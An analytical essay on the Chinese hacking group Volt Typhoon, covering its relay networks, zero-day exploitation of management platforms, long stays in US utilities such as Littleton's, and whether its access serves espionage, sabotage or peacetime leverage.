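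A blocklist is a list of internet addresses from which an organisation refuses connections. It works best when attackers keep using the same addresses and nobody else does. Attackers who use a standing botnet keep the same addresses fairly consistently, while those who build a chain on demand do not.

| | Standing botnet | Chain built on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Between operations | Infected devices wait for instructions | Operators keep knowledge of devices they can break into |
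| Use of one device | Often weeks or months, with reinfection if necessary | Typically a single operation |
| What a takedown can remove | Malware and control servers | Individual links, which the operators can replace |

The router in Cameroon stayed connected to the energy firm's servers for more than three months. If defenders had added it to a blocklist a week after the first connection, they would still have blocked it for over 90% of that time. But if the operators connect for only four hours, through a chain they never use again, an entry made the next day is too late to block them and may block the router's innocent owner.

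Standing botnets can also be too large for blocklists to keep up with. Black Lotus Labs counted over 60,000 active devices in Raptor Train at its peak in June 2023, and more than 200,000 over its lifetime. New devices join as owners patch or replace old ones. Mandiant called the resulting problem "IOC extinction". An indicator of compromise (IOC) is a trace, such as an address, that defenders associate with a known attacker. It quickly stops identifying an attacker when one group can use several networks and several groups can use the same one.

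The NCSC and its partners therefore advise organisations to use threat feeds that update continuously and to learn what normally connects to their edge devices. For organisations at greater risk, they also recommend lists of permitted addresses and certificates that prove a connection comes from one of the organisation's own machines. A certificate check does not depend on recognising the relay, so it works just as well when the relay is new. It helps less against an intruder who breaks into the gateway itself.

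Takedowns have a mixed record. The FBI ended the KV cluster, and JDY lost more than half its devices but had regained them by 2026. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* announced the disruption of Raptor Train in September 2024, after its operators tried and failed to stop the FBI. These operations took time and equipment from the hackers and exposed their methods, but the hackers still had a supply of vulnerable routers and the skill to hijack them.

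Silent Train leaves even less to seize. Horka told Kapko that "there isn't one network to take down". Lumen says it quietly disrupted some of the activity over three years. Warning victims probably did more good, because victims who know about an intrusion can close the way in. Publishing findings may also force the operators to change their methods. For example, KV activity paused after the disclosures of May 2023, though it resumed that August.

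Like Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group has changed its relays. *Lilac Typhoon aboard the Indigo Train* (2025), a conference talk by Black Lotus Labs, described the group's move from an array of hijacked modems and routers to a "malwareless" successor. A takedown that works by deleting malware would therefore have little to remove.

### Zero-days in management platforms

The operators also used Silent Train to exploit at least four confirmed zero-days and one likely one, all in central management platforms, which administrators use to control many other machines. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) lists the confirmed products as Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator, and the likely one as Quest KACE. An SD-WAN is a system for running the links between an organisation's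 sites from one place. Many IT companies use N-central to look after their customers' computers, so a single break-in could give access to several organisations.

In the usual intrusion that CISA described in 2024, the operators had to find an administrator's password and then move from machine to machine. On a management platform they could skip most of this, because the platform already has a map of the network and authority over the machines in it. Administrators use it to control computers and transfer files. Investigators found that the intruders had used these features, harvested credentials, run web shells in memory, and in several cases erased or altered logs.

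This is still living off the land once the intruder is inside, and arguably a purer form of it. But it depends on a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about, and an exploit for such a flaw is a highly specialized tool. The description of a group that needs little beyond Windows and a stolen password is therefore incomplete. It came largely from investigations that could reconstruct events inside a network better than the original break-in. Lumen's warnings gave investigators a reason to look at the management platforms, and some earlier cases with no known point of entry may have begun the same way.

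*Inside KeyDrift* (2026), published by Cisco's threat research team, Talos, on the same day as Lumen's report, describes custom malware found on Cisco SD-WAN controllers, which coordinate the links between sites. The malware, KeyDrift, hides inside a legitimate program already running on the controller. From there it can read control messages after the controller has decrypted them, and collect the keys that protect traffic between the sites. Anyone who could also capture that traffic could presumably read it. The observed targets were in space and satellite services, defence and aerospace technology, and policy research.

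Talos tracks the intruders as UAT-11473 and has high confidence that their infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Silent Train. This overlap does not establish who they are, because hackers can share relays, as the QTFY case shows, and more than one group can exploit the same flaw. But Lumen describes Silent Train as Volt Typhoon's own system, and chains that operators assemble for a single use seem harder to share than a standing botnet. It is reasonable to treat KeyDrift as probably connected with Volt Typhoon, but not yet as an established part of its methods.

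If the connection is real, the group uses elaborate malware when built-in tools can't do what it needs. Windows has tools for copying an account database, but an SD-WAN controller has no ordinary feature for quietly collecting keys over a long period.

In February 2026 Cisco Talos reported evidence that attackers had exploited the Cisco flaw for at least three years. It attributed the activity to a cluster it calls UAT-8616. During those years a victim could have installed every available patch and still been open to attack.

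Patching may not end the access either. In an intrusion Mandiant investigated, unauthorised connections to the victim's SD-WAN systems began in late 2025. More appeared from March 2026, on a device whose software no longer had the flaw. Cisco confirmed that the intruders were not using a second, related flaw, and Mandiant thought they might be using stolen certificates. If so, the victim had the same problem as an organisation that patches its VPN gateway but doesn't change the stolen passwords.

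The US National Security Agency's notice *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026) recommends sending these devices' logs to a separate server. An intruder who controls the device can then erase its local logs but not the copies already sent to the server.

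## How long do they stay, and what does staying involve?

CISA reports that Volt Typhoon kept access to "some" victims' networks for at least five years, and other details in its advisory make such long stays more plausible. At one victim, the operators probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years. At another, they copied it twice in nine months. In one compromise, an industry partner of the agencies saw them stealing credentials at regular intervals.

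The five-year figure is best read as the time between the oldest and newest traces that investigators could find. It may be too low, because old traces disappear. Access may also not have been continuous, since the operators could have lost it at some point and had to break in again. How far back investigators can trace an intrusion depends partly on which records a computer keeps. CISA directs defenders to certain Windows application logs that can show that someone copied the account database, because these logs stay on a machine longer than the security logs.

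### The Littleton case

The fullest public account of a single stay comes from Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people about 30 miles northwest of Boston. Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supplies the town with electricity and water, and neighbouring Boxborough with electricity. The utility has no power plants and isn't part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that moves power over long distances.

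The intruders got in by February 2023 through a flaw in a firewall. The more convincing explanation is that an outside security provider had failed to install a patch, as the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, reports. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article on the case, describes the flaw as a year old. In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, Nick Lawler, the utility's general manager, calls the flaw a zero-day, but he said he had never heard the term before, and the flaw may have been one when it was first discovered.

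Once inside, the intruders stole login details and posed as an employee, and they installed no malware, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. This was fairly easy because the network was "flat", so anyone with administrator credentials could reach all of it, and because staff did not regularly change the passwords for important systems.

The utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI on a Friday afternoon in November 2023, the week before Thanksgiving. A caller told Lawler that he was an FBI agent and that Littleton was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon. The caller then asked Lawler to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler suspected a scam and called the local FBI office to check. He still had doubts until federal agents, including some from CISA, arrived on Monday morning.

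By then, sensors had been on the utility's OT network for a month or two, through a programme to help public utilities monitor their equipment. No published account credits the sensors with raising the alarm, but they were useful once people knew what to look for. In a case study of the incident, Dragos (2025) describes speeding up installation of its monitoring system. Its analysts then saw the intruders using Remote Desktop and Windows file sharing to move between machines close to the OT.

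The intruders took data, but no sensitive customer information. A Dragos expert quoted in The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* said they were after OT operating procedures and information about the physical layout of the grid. Dragos withheld much of the detail because law-enforcement operations were continuing.

The intruders do not seem to have gained control of any equipment. MITRE's summary attributes this to segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't freely enter another. That is hard to reconcile with the power association's description of a flat network, or with Dragos's finding that IT and OT traffic shared a network. There may have been a partial barrier, or the intruders may not have tried to cross into the OT yet. CBS News reports only that investigators caught them before they had operational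 control.

Federal officials wanted to watch how the intruders worked before evicting them. Lawler agreed, which left the network exposed for about another month. The utility then rebuilt the network from scratch with CISA's help and isolated its important parts from one another, at a cost of more than $50,000. CISA later tested the utility's defences by attacking them with permission. A year after the incident, Lawler said it had harmed neither the utility nor its customers.

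SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives Dragos's figure of more than 300 days, which must include the month when investigators were watching the intruders. The intruders got in during February, and the FBI called the utility 262 to 289 days later, depending on the day they entered. They had access for around 300 days, but their dwell time, which ends at discovery, was about nine months. That treats discovery as the day the utility found out, and the FBI must have known a little earlier.

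Littleton may not be typical. CBS News found no other utility willing to talk about being hacked by China, and Dragos wrote its case study to promote its products. Still, the stolen logins and the intruders' interest in OT documents match what CISA found elsewhere, and the utility has been open about its mistakes.

### Keeping the ability to return

The operators are disconnected for nearly all of a long stay. Their Silent Train sessions averaged about four hours, and CISA found that they returned over several years to check that their access still worked and sometimes to improve it. Tim Haugh, a former head of the National Security Agency, told CBS News that they were trying to "lay dormant".

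CISA also cites industry reports that the operators steal credentials and study the network but don't take other data. That isn't always true, because CISA itself describes the theft of OT documents from a file server, and Littleton lost similar material. Both accounts still fit an operator who makes occasional, short visits for a particular purpose.

Between visits, the operators mainly need to keep the ability to return. This gets harder as the victim's network changes, even if nobody suspects an intrusion.

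Stolen logins go out of date fastest, because people change their passwords and organisations usually close an administrator's account when that person leaves. A copy of the account database therefore loses value every year, which is the most likely reason the operators steal it again. They need to do so much less often where passwords rarely change, as at Littleton. Holding several accounts also helps, because access then doesn't depend on one person staying in the job.

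An upgrade can shut intruders out by accident. A utility might replace an old VPN gateway because it is slow, and so remove the flaw that the operators used or add a second identity check that they can't pass. This is one reason the operators would want advance warning of upgrades, and they apparently looked for it in administrators' browsing histories. The public evidence doesn't show how often Volt Typhoon lost access this way or how often it had a second route ready.

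Another set of intrusions, which used the Brickstorm backdoor, provides better evidence of reserve routes. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) attribute these intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related groups that they suspect are Chinese. The victims since March 2025 have included law firms, technology companies and providers of online software. The hackers typically did their hands-on work through one infected appliance and kept at least two others as backups. They also set the backdoor to start again whenever an appliance restarted.

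At one victim, the hackers installed a new copy of Brickstorm after the organisation had begun investigating. Yoder and colleagues concluded that the hackers were monitoring the victim and could adapt quickly. The hackers had set the new copy not to contact them until a date months in the future. An organisation that cleaned its systems and then saw no suspicious traffic for several weeks might well conclude, wrongly, that the intruders had gone.

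Operators also need to keep their knowledge of the network up to date. CISA says Volt Typhoon keeps putting resources into understanding its victims' networks after breaking in. A network diagram stolen three years ago may show servers that no longer exist, and it won't show monitoring software the victim has bought since. An operator who relies on the old diagram could set off an alarm on the first visit in months.

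Each visit to maintain access is also a chance to make a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator returns every three months for five years and spends four hours in the network each time. The operator would make 20 visits and spend 80 hours there, less than 0.2% of the five years. If each visit independently has a 2% chance of exposing the intrusion, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. With monthly visits, it would be about 70%. An operator who already has a good password therefore has a strong reason to leave the network alone, but the password may stop working if the operator waits too long.

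### Why dwell-time statistics look so short

Most intrusions investigators handle are much shorter than these. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives figures for the company's 2025 investigations, and Dragos (2026) gives one for ransomware that reached OT.

| Source | Intrusions | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | All those it investigated in 2025 | Median 14 days |
| Dragos | Ransomware in OT, 2025 | Average 42 days |
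| Mandiant | Espionage, 2025 | Median 122 days |
| Yoder and colleagues | Brickstorm | Average 393 days |

The averages and medians aren't directly comparable, because a few very long intrusions can raise an average while hardly affecting a median. But the difference between espionage and everything else is too large for this to explain. Ransomware groups have to reveal themselves to get paid, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers. The overall median therefore partly measures how soon criminals announce themselves, and is a poor guide to how quickly defenders would notice an intruder who wanted to stay hidden.

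The overall median stay rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes this largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans in IT jobs under false pretences. It adds that intruders who stay for more than a year often rely more on legitimate credentials than custom malware, as Volt Typhoon does.

Long stays are also harder to measure. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which would cover less than a quarter of an average Brickstorm intrusion. Yoder and colleagues often could not tell how the hackers got in, because the relevant records had expired. Investigators may then have to count from the earliest surviving trace, which makes the dwell time they report too short.

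A larger problem is that the statistics omit intrusions that nobody found. Suppose defenders find 60 of 100 intrusions within a month, find 20 after two years and never find the other 20. The published median would cover only the 80 they found, and it would be under a month because 60 of those 80 were found that quickly. Yet 40 of the 100 intrusions would have lasted two years or more, assuming the 20 undiscovered ones lasted at least that long.

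Better detection can even make the statistics look worse. Suppose the 60 short intrusions each lasted 15 days, and the average for all 80 known cases is about 194 days. Defenders then search harder and find ten of the hidden intrusions, each four years old. The average rises to about 334 days, but the median stays at 15, so anyone tracking only the median would see no change.

Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google warned in September 2025 that companies might keep finding traces of the Brickstorm campaign for at least two more years. In several cases the hackers had already removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only by examining old backups. Victims without such backups might be missing from the 393-day average stay.

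The published durations for Volt Typhoon could be longer or shorter than its typical stay. They come from a handful of cases, and agencies trying to alarm utilities have good reason to publicise the longest one. Many of the group's other known victims may have had it in their networks for only weeks or months. But the intrusions that nobody has found are probably longer than average, because they are still going on.

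### Are they still there?

Volt Typhoon is still breaking into infrastructure, and it very probably still has access that nobody has found. In February 2026, Dragos reported that Voltzite, the cluster it says overlaps with Volt Typhoon, was active throughout 2025. Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, told reporters that the group was "still very active" in the United States and allied countries.

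Dragos also saw the group's activity change. In earlier cases, the group had mostly taken documents from IT networks. During 2025, it entered the operations of American pipeline companies through cellular gateways, devices that connect remote equipment over the mobile phone network. It then moved to engineering workstations, the computers staff use to configure industrial equipment. There it extracted configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which conditions would make a process shut down.

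Dragos therefore raised the group to Stage 2 of its scale for attacks on industrial systems, at which attackers can develop and test an attack on particular equipment. The gateways also matter for keeping access, because intruders who can reach a pipeline's equipment through its mobile connections may remain even after the head office changes every password.

A group called SYLVANITE breaks into networks and passes its access to Volt Typhoon. Dragos directly observed SYLVANITE while responding to incidents at American electricity and water utilities. SYLVANITE broke in through flaws in Ivanti products and took credentials from the victims' account systems, so Volt Typhoon could start with working logins. Dragos also reports technical overlaps between SYLVANITE and UNC5221, one of the groups behind Brickstorm. These overlaps make some connection between the Volt Typhoon and Brickstorm campaigns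 plausible, but they could also reflect only shared tools or suppliers.

Lee also said, in The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, that there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". He said several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the group, but many water utilities would probably never be able to. He expected part of US infrastructure to remain compromised.

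Nobody can check Lee's claim about intrusions that will never be found, and his company sells the monitoring he thinks utilities lack. But his reasoning is sound. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of its annual findings, reports that only 46% of its assessments found adequate monitoring of OT networks. The assessed organisations had presumably at least sought outside help, so the proportion is likely to be lower among small water companies. Littleton had sensors but still learned of its intrusion through a phone call from the FBI.

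The October 2026 findings about Silent Train show that the activity continued after Dragos's report. But evidence of new break-ins doesn't show how many old footholds survive. Some victims have rebuilt their networks, as Littleton did, and others will have shut the operators out by accident when they replaced equipment or changed passwords. The FBI's figure of about 200 victims dates from late 2023, and US officials have said any total is probably an underestimate.

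## What is the access for, and would it work?

The American agencies think Volt Typhoon wants to be able to disrupt infrastructure during a crisis or war. The evidence for this is good, though mostly circumstantial, and more recent findings show that the group also spies. It is much less clear how much damage China could do with the access.

### The case for sabotage

CISA and its American partners judge with high confidence that the group is preparing to disrupt infrastructure, based on its targets and what its operators do once inside. A small water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want, but it has pumps that an attacker could disrupt. Espionage also doesn't easily explain why an intruder who holds every password would take very little.

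CISA concludes that Volt Typhoon mainly collects information that would help it cause physical effects later. From one victim's file server, the operators took diagrams and documents about supervisory control systems (which let staff run equipment at distant sites), relays (which detect faults and trip circuit breakers) and switchgear (the breakers and switches). At another victim, they looked through folders of construction drawings. At some facilities, they could have reached the surveillance cameras.

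The locations of the targets also fit preparation for a war over Taiwan. In a July 2025 talk reported in The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*, Brett Leatherman, the FBI's assistant director for cyber, said the group had concentrated on infrastructure around the US Navy, particularly in island communities like Guam. American forces would depend on Guam in such a war, and cutting its power, water or communications could slow them down without a direct attack on a base.

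None of this shows that anyone in Beijing has decided to use the access. The agencies are confident that the group is preparing for disruption, but their confidence doesn't extend to what China would disrupt or when. In CyberScoop's *Feds still trying to crack Volt Typhoon hackers’ intentions, goals*, Steve Casapulla, then CISA's acting chief strategy officer, said the agency was still working out the group's end goal. He wondered whether it was to stop a few cranes at one port or to stop all the ports by shutting down the databases that track cargo.

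### Espionage, or both

Bamber and Shelley call Volt Typhoon a long-running espionage campaign and classify the incident as data theft and hijacking, but they also report the assessment that the group was pre-positioning. In 2023, little public evidence could distinguish espionage from pre-positioning, because both begin with gaining quiet access and studying the network.

The October 2026 findings on Silent Train, the group's system of temporary relays, strengthen the case for espionage. Michael Horka of Black Lotus Labs told Zetter that his team had seen the operators take documents about military operations and network structure, as well as credentials for long-term access. He thinks the purpose is "a combination of the two". Some victims handled geospatial intelligence or sensitive military and police communications, which have intelligence value in themselves.

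This seems to conflict with CISA's finding that the intruders take little data. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of victims differ. CISA's 2024 advisory drew on investigations at infrastructure operators, while Lumen's notifications also went to defence contractors and universities with military ties. The group may take more data from victims that hold more of value to it. It may also have changed its habits since 2024.

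Either way, "they steal very little" no longer describes the whole campaign, and the case that the access is meant for sabotage has to rest mainly on the water and energy victims, where it is still strong. The stolen military documents don't weaken it much, because anyone planning to disrupt a base's communications would also need to identify the links the base depends on. Black Lotus Labs itself interprets the choice of victims as a deliberate effort to keep access to systems that would matter in an Indo-Pacific crisis.

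### How Salt Typhoon differs

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, ran a campaign aimed mainly at intelligence. It broke into American telephone companies. *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, an article from CISAC, Stanford University's security studies centre, says the group copied conversations and built the ability to track intelligence officers and law enforcement agents. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, compares the campaign with China's theft of US government personnel records in 2015 and treats Volt Typhoon as a different kind of breach.

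Governments care about the difference because they generally tolerate spying more than preparation for sabotage. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says American officials saw Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation, whereas Salt Typhoon resembled what the United States does to its own adversaries.

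How long intruders stay doesn't show whether they are spying or preparing for sabotage. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that two years on the United States still cannot be confident of having removed Salt Typhoon. A joint advisory that CISA announced in August 2025, on activity overlapping with Salt Typhoon, covers persistent access to telecommunications, transport, hotel and military networks. Phone records, hotel bookings and travel data would help an intelligence service track people, while access to a water pump would not.

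But access to a phone company can serve both spying and sabotage. An intruder able to copy calls may also be able to interrupt them, so "Salt Typhoon spies, Volt Typhoon sabotages" describes each group's behavior to date more accurately than its capabilities.

The two may also work for different organizations. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, said on a Lawfare podcast that preparing disruptive attacks on infrastructure typically falls to the Chinese military. CSIS calls Volt Typhoon's operators military without qualification. That attribution is probably right, but it is partly inferred from the group's apparent purpose, so it isn't independent evidence of that purpose.

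### China's denial

China says the United States invented the campaign. In *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up of “Volt Typhoon”* (2024), Mao Ning of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware group, and that American agencies and security companies had framed China to win budgets and contracts.

The detailed argument comes from three reports that the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) published in April, July and October 2024 with a national laboratory and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. CVERC identified the ransomware group as Dark Power. Its evidence was that internet addresses associated with Volt Typhoon were hidden under the back cover of a report on Dark Power by the security company ThreatMon. CVERC alleged that US intelligence had then pressed ThreatMon to remove the addresses.

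Check Your Fact asked the companies about this for *Beijing Claims ‘Volt Typhoon’ Is A US Disinformation Campaign* (2024). ThreatMon denied any pressure and said that two groups can share indicators without being linked. Trellix, another company that CVERC cited, said its research did not support the connection either. Quentin Hodgson of the research organisation RAND could not verify the story of the hidden addresses, but suggested that ThreatMon might have reused an old file template. The Chinese embassy had no further comment when asked about ThreatMon's reply.

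The companies have the better argument. Hackers share hijacked devices, so a shared IP address is weak evidence that two groups are the same. A ransomware group is also unlikely to have waited months without demanding money.

CVERC also thought that CISA and Mandiant contradicted each other. CISA had said Volt Typhoon exploited Ivanti's remote-access products, while Mandiant said it had "not directly observed" the group doing so successfully. As The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* points out, Mandiant was describing only what it had seen itself. Mandiant had linked Volt Typhoon, with medium confidence, to a cluster of activity that was probing Ivanti devices.

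CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) describes Marble, a US intelligence toolkit that disguises the origin of malicious code and can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. Marble makes a false trail technically possible. But it works by altering programs, and Volt Typhoon leaves so few behind that investigators attribute it mostly from its targets and behaviour. CVERC adds that American agencies can imitate other groups' methods. Nobody can rule out imitation from methods alone, but here it would mean that American agencies had broken into American utilities for years and had deceived or recruited several governments and competing companies. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* found no new evidence for the third report's central claim.

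CVERC's complaint about American conduct is stronger. It cites leaked documents to argue that the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts network equipment bound for foreign customers, plants backdoors in it, and itself called this pre-positioning. Such operations are a fair reason to doubt that the US government objects to pre-positioning in principle, but they have no bearing on who broke into the utility in Littleton.

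CVERC's suggested motive is also somewhat plausible. It says American agencies wanted Congress to renew Section 702, a law that permits surveillance of foreigners' communications through American companies. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, thought the reports were poor, but told Check Your Fact that governments do use major incidents to justify legislation. However, an agency can use a real intrusion for that purpose and doesn't need to invent one.

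### The meeting in Geneva

Chinese officials may have been less categorical in private. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* quotes a passage from that report, in which Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, indicated that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues directly said that China was responsible.

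*China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the newspaper's source as calling the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

This evidence is modest, because the accounts come from unnamed American officials and a diplomat can discuss the cause of an alleged attack without conceding that his side carried it out. But a warning about Taiwan would be an odd response from a government that believed a ransomware gang was to blame. If the Americans understood Wang correctly, the access was already useful as a threat in peacetime.

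### From an office network to a physical effect

An intruder on the IT network first has to reach the OT, which is easy where stolen passwords or saved connections lead there and may be very hard where the utility has separated the two networks properly. The German research institute SWP (2024) notes that older OT was designed when it had no connection to other networks. An intruder who reaches it may therefore find little to stop them.

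The attacker must then know what to do there. Opening a circuit breaker is simple in principle, but the attacker has to know which breaker supplies what, and whether the grid will route power around the gap. Damaging equipment is harder, because relays and safety systems are designed to shut a machine down before it destroys itself. This makes the stolen relay and switchgear documents more worrying than their small volume suggests. Dragos's finding that the group had studied what would make pipeline processes shut down is worrying for the same reason.

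Timing is difficult for an attacker waiting for a war. An attack that comes too early warns the victims and gives them time to repair the damage before the fighting starts, while one that comes too late misses the ships it was meant to delay because they have already left port. The attacker also can't rehearse properly, since a realistic test on the victim's equipment might reveal the access.

The effect of an attack also depends on how the utility's staff respond. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. A water company can often run its equipment by hand too, and stored water gives it time to do so. Manual operation works less well if the staff have never practised it, or if dozens of sites fail at once.

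Some disruption doesn't require access to OT. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, shut down its own pipeline for several days after criminals put ransomware on its IT systems. Casapulla's cargo database is a similar case, and at a telecommunications company the computer network more or less is the service. CISA also mentions interference with the cooling of server rooms. So how much an attacker needs beyond IT access to cause a serious effect varies a good deal by sector, and is probably greatest for damage to heavy machinery.

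### Two attacks that went ahead

There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has used its access to disrupt anything. Two attacks in Europe, which investigators attribute to Russian groups, illustrate what can happen when hackers use their access for disruption.

The first was in Ukraine. Mandiant reported in 2023 that Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, had broken into a Ukrainian electricity organisation by June 2022. The hackers reached the substation control system through a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and may have had access to that system for up to three months. On 10 October 2022 they used one of the control system's own programs to send it commands. These probably opened the substation's breakers and caused a power cut, on a day when Russian missiles were hitting infrastructure across the country.

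This was living off the land in the OT itself, because the hackers brought a small set of instructions and the control system's own software carried them out. Mandiant thought they might have developed this part of the attack in as little as two months. The route is also worrying because, according to CISA, Volt Typhoon's operators reached a server at the American water organisation that managed virtual machines and was next to the OT.

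Two days after the power cut, Sandworm released a wiper, a program that destroys data, in the victim's IT network. The wiper did not reach the hypervisor or the control system. Mandiant found this odd because the hackers had already removed other traces from the control system, and suggested that different people involved in the operation might have coordinated badly. Mandiant did not publish how long the power cut lasted, so it is hard to judge how much it mattered compared with the missile strikes.

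The Polish attack was broader and achieved less. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, reported in January 2026 that hackers had struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers on 29 December 2025. The attackers presumably timed the attack to coincide with the cold weather and snowstorms.

The hackers got into the farms' networks through edge devices. They then damaged the software on controllers and communications equipment, often using default passwords. The grid operator lost its remote connection to the farms, but they kept producing electricity. CERT Polska judged that even losing all of the farms' output would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

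The hackers had spent months inside the heating plant's systems and stolen sensitive information, which makes this case the closer parallel to Volt Typhoon. They then tried to run a wiper, but EDR software blocked it and the heat stayed on. Long, quiet access had taught them a great deal, but they still needed a malicious program for the final step, which the plant's defences could recognise.

Investigators disagree about who did it. CERT Polska pointed to a Russian group often called Berserk Bear, which had been known mainly for espionage, while the security company ESET suspected Sandworm. If CERT Polska is right, the group's years of spying did not mean it would limit itself to espionage.

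### Maschmeyer's trilemma

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers a general explanation for results like these. He argues that hacking is a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly turns a system against its owner. Subversion carries less risk than force, but it depends on flaws the attacker has to find and on systems the attacker doesn't fully understand.

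Maschmeyer thinks this creates a trade-off between speed (how soon the operation produces its effect), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how far the attacker can steer the system and the consequences). An attacker who hurries has less time to learn the system, so makes more mistakes or settles for a small effect. Doing more harm usually requires compromising more systems, or better-protected ones, which takes longer and gives defenders more chances to notice. Maschmeyer studied five major operations against Ukraine and found that the trade-off limited the strategic value of all five.

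| | Ukraine, October 2022 | Poland, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About four months from the first known access to the power cut | Months of access at the heating plant |
| Intensity | One known power cut, of unpublished length | More than 30 farms hit, but no loss of electricity or heat |
| Control | Hackers probably opened breakers at a chosen time | Hackers broke equipment but did not control generation |

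Both cases fit Maschmeyer's claim reasonably well. Sandworm had good control over one substation and a limited effect, while the attackers in Poland reached many sites and controlled none well. But the terms are loose enough that almost any disappointing operation would fit. Maschmeyer also claims only a tendency, which two cases can't do much to confirm or refute. And Sandworm's OT development took two months, which suggests that attackers may now give up less by working quickly.

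Attacks in 2026 show that physical effects don't always take long preparation. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) describes a wave of attacks by Iran-backed hackers who exploited flaws in industrial controllers at American water utilities. At least 12 states reported attacks in July, and in several of them operators reportedly lost control of equipment and water pressure fell. In August, *The Telegraph* reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. But the hackers seem to have hit whatever was exposed, which is of limited use to a military that needs to disable a particular port on a particular day.

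Pre-positioning can be seen as an attempt to escape the trilemma by doing the slow work in advance. An operator who has studied a network for three years could act within minutes of an order. But the access has to last until then, and each additional victim raises the chance of discovery.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has access to 100 utilities, and that each has an independent 10% chance of suffering an outage on the chosen day. The attack would cause ten outages on average, and almost certainly at least one. But if the plan depends on three particular utilities failing together, its chance of success is one in a thousand. On these assumptions, the access would work well for spreading disorder but poorly for precise military effects. Assuming independence is too generous to the attacker in one respect, because a single public advisory could lead many utilities to change their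 passwords in the same month. An attacker could also improve the odds by putting far more effort into the few places that matter most, which may well include Guam.

### Has the campaign failed?

Some American officials say China has already lost much of what it built. Kristina Walter, then director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, said in July 2025 that "they really failed", referring to Volt Typhoon's aim of persisting quietly in domestic networks for a very long time, according to The Record. The agencies and companies had found the intruders, worked out their methods and taught others to look for them. After the 2024 advisory, infrastructure owners contacted the agencies to say they had found Volt Typhoon too. Leatherman said exposure had forced the hackers to abandon methods that used to work.

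However, Dragos and Lumen both found the group still active long after the 2024 advisory. According to Kapko, the group had been using Silent Train since late 2023, so it had replacement relays well before Walter declared the campaign a failure.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as failure. The operators failed to stay secret at the victims that investigators found, and they had to change their methods. But they had been inside some of those networks for years, and they could still break into new ones afterwards. Walter gave no figures for how many footholds the agencies had removed. She also had a reason to sound confident, since a government that wants to discourage an adversary will not advertise the adversary's successes. Dragos and Lumen sell security services and have the opposite incentive, but they have published much more evidence. "Failed" looks too strong, and it would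 be easier to defend saying that the campaign was disrupted and the operators were set back.

Neither side has evidence that settles whether the remaining access would work in a war. An intruder can keep access to a network for five years and still be able to reach only a billing server.

### Leverage without an attack

The access may be valuable to China even if nobody ever uses it. In *The Cyber Gap* (2026), Ferren, Segal and Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argue that China wants leverage in peacetime as well as the ability to cause havoc in a conflict. An American president deciding whether to defend Taiwan might hesitate if China could cut off water supplies in the United States. CFR's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* likewise describes access that could constrain American decisions in a confrontation.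 The access doesn't have to be reliable for this purpose, as long as Washington can't rule out serious disruption.

The access is hard to use as a threat, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it, and a victim that knows about an intruder can remove it. China can still use the threat if the Americans know that the access exists but not where all of it is. That is roughly the present situation, partly because of the American advisories. China may not have planned this, since the operators' efforts to hide suggest that they would have preferred to go unnoticed. The leverage may be a second-best outcome for them.

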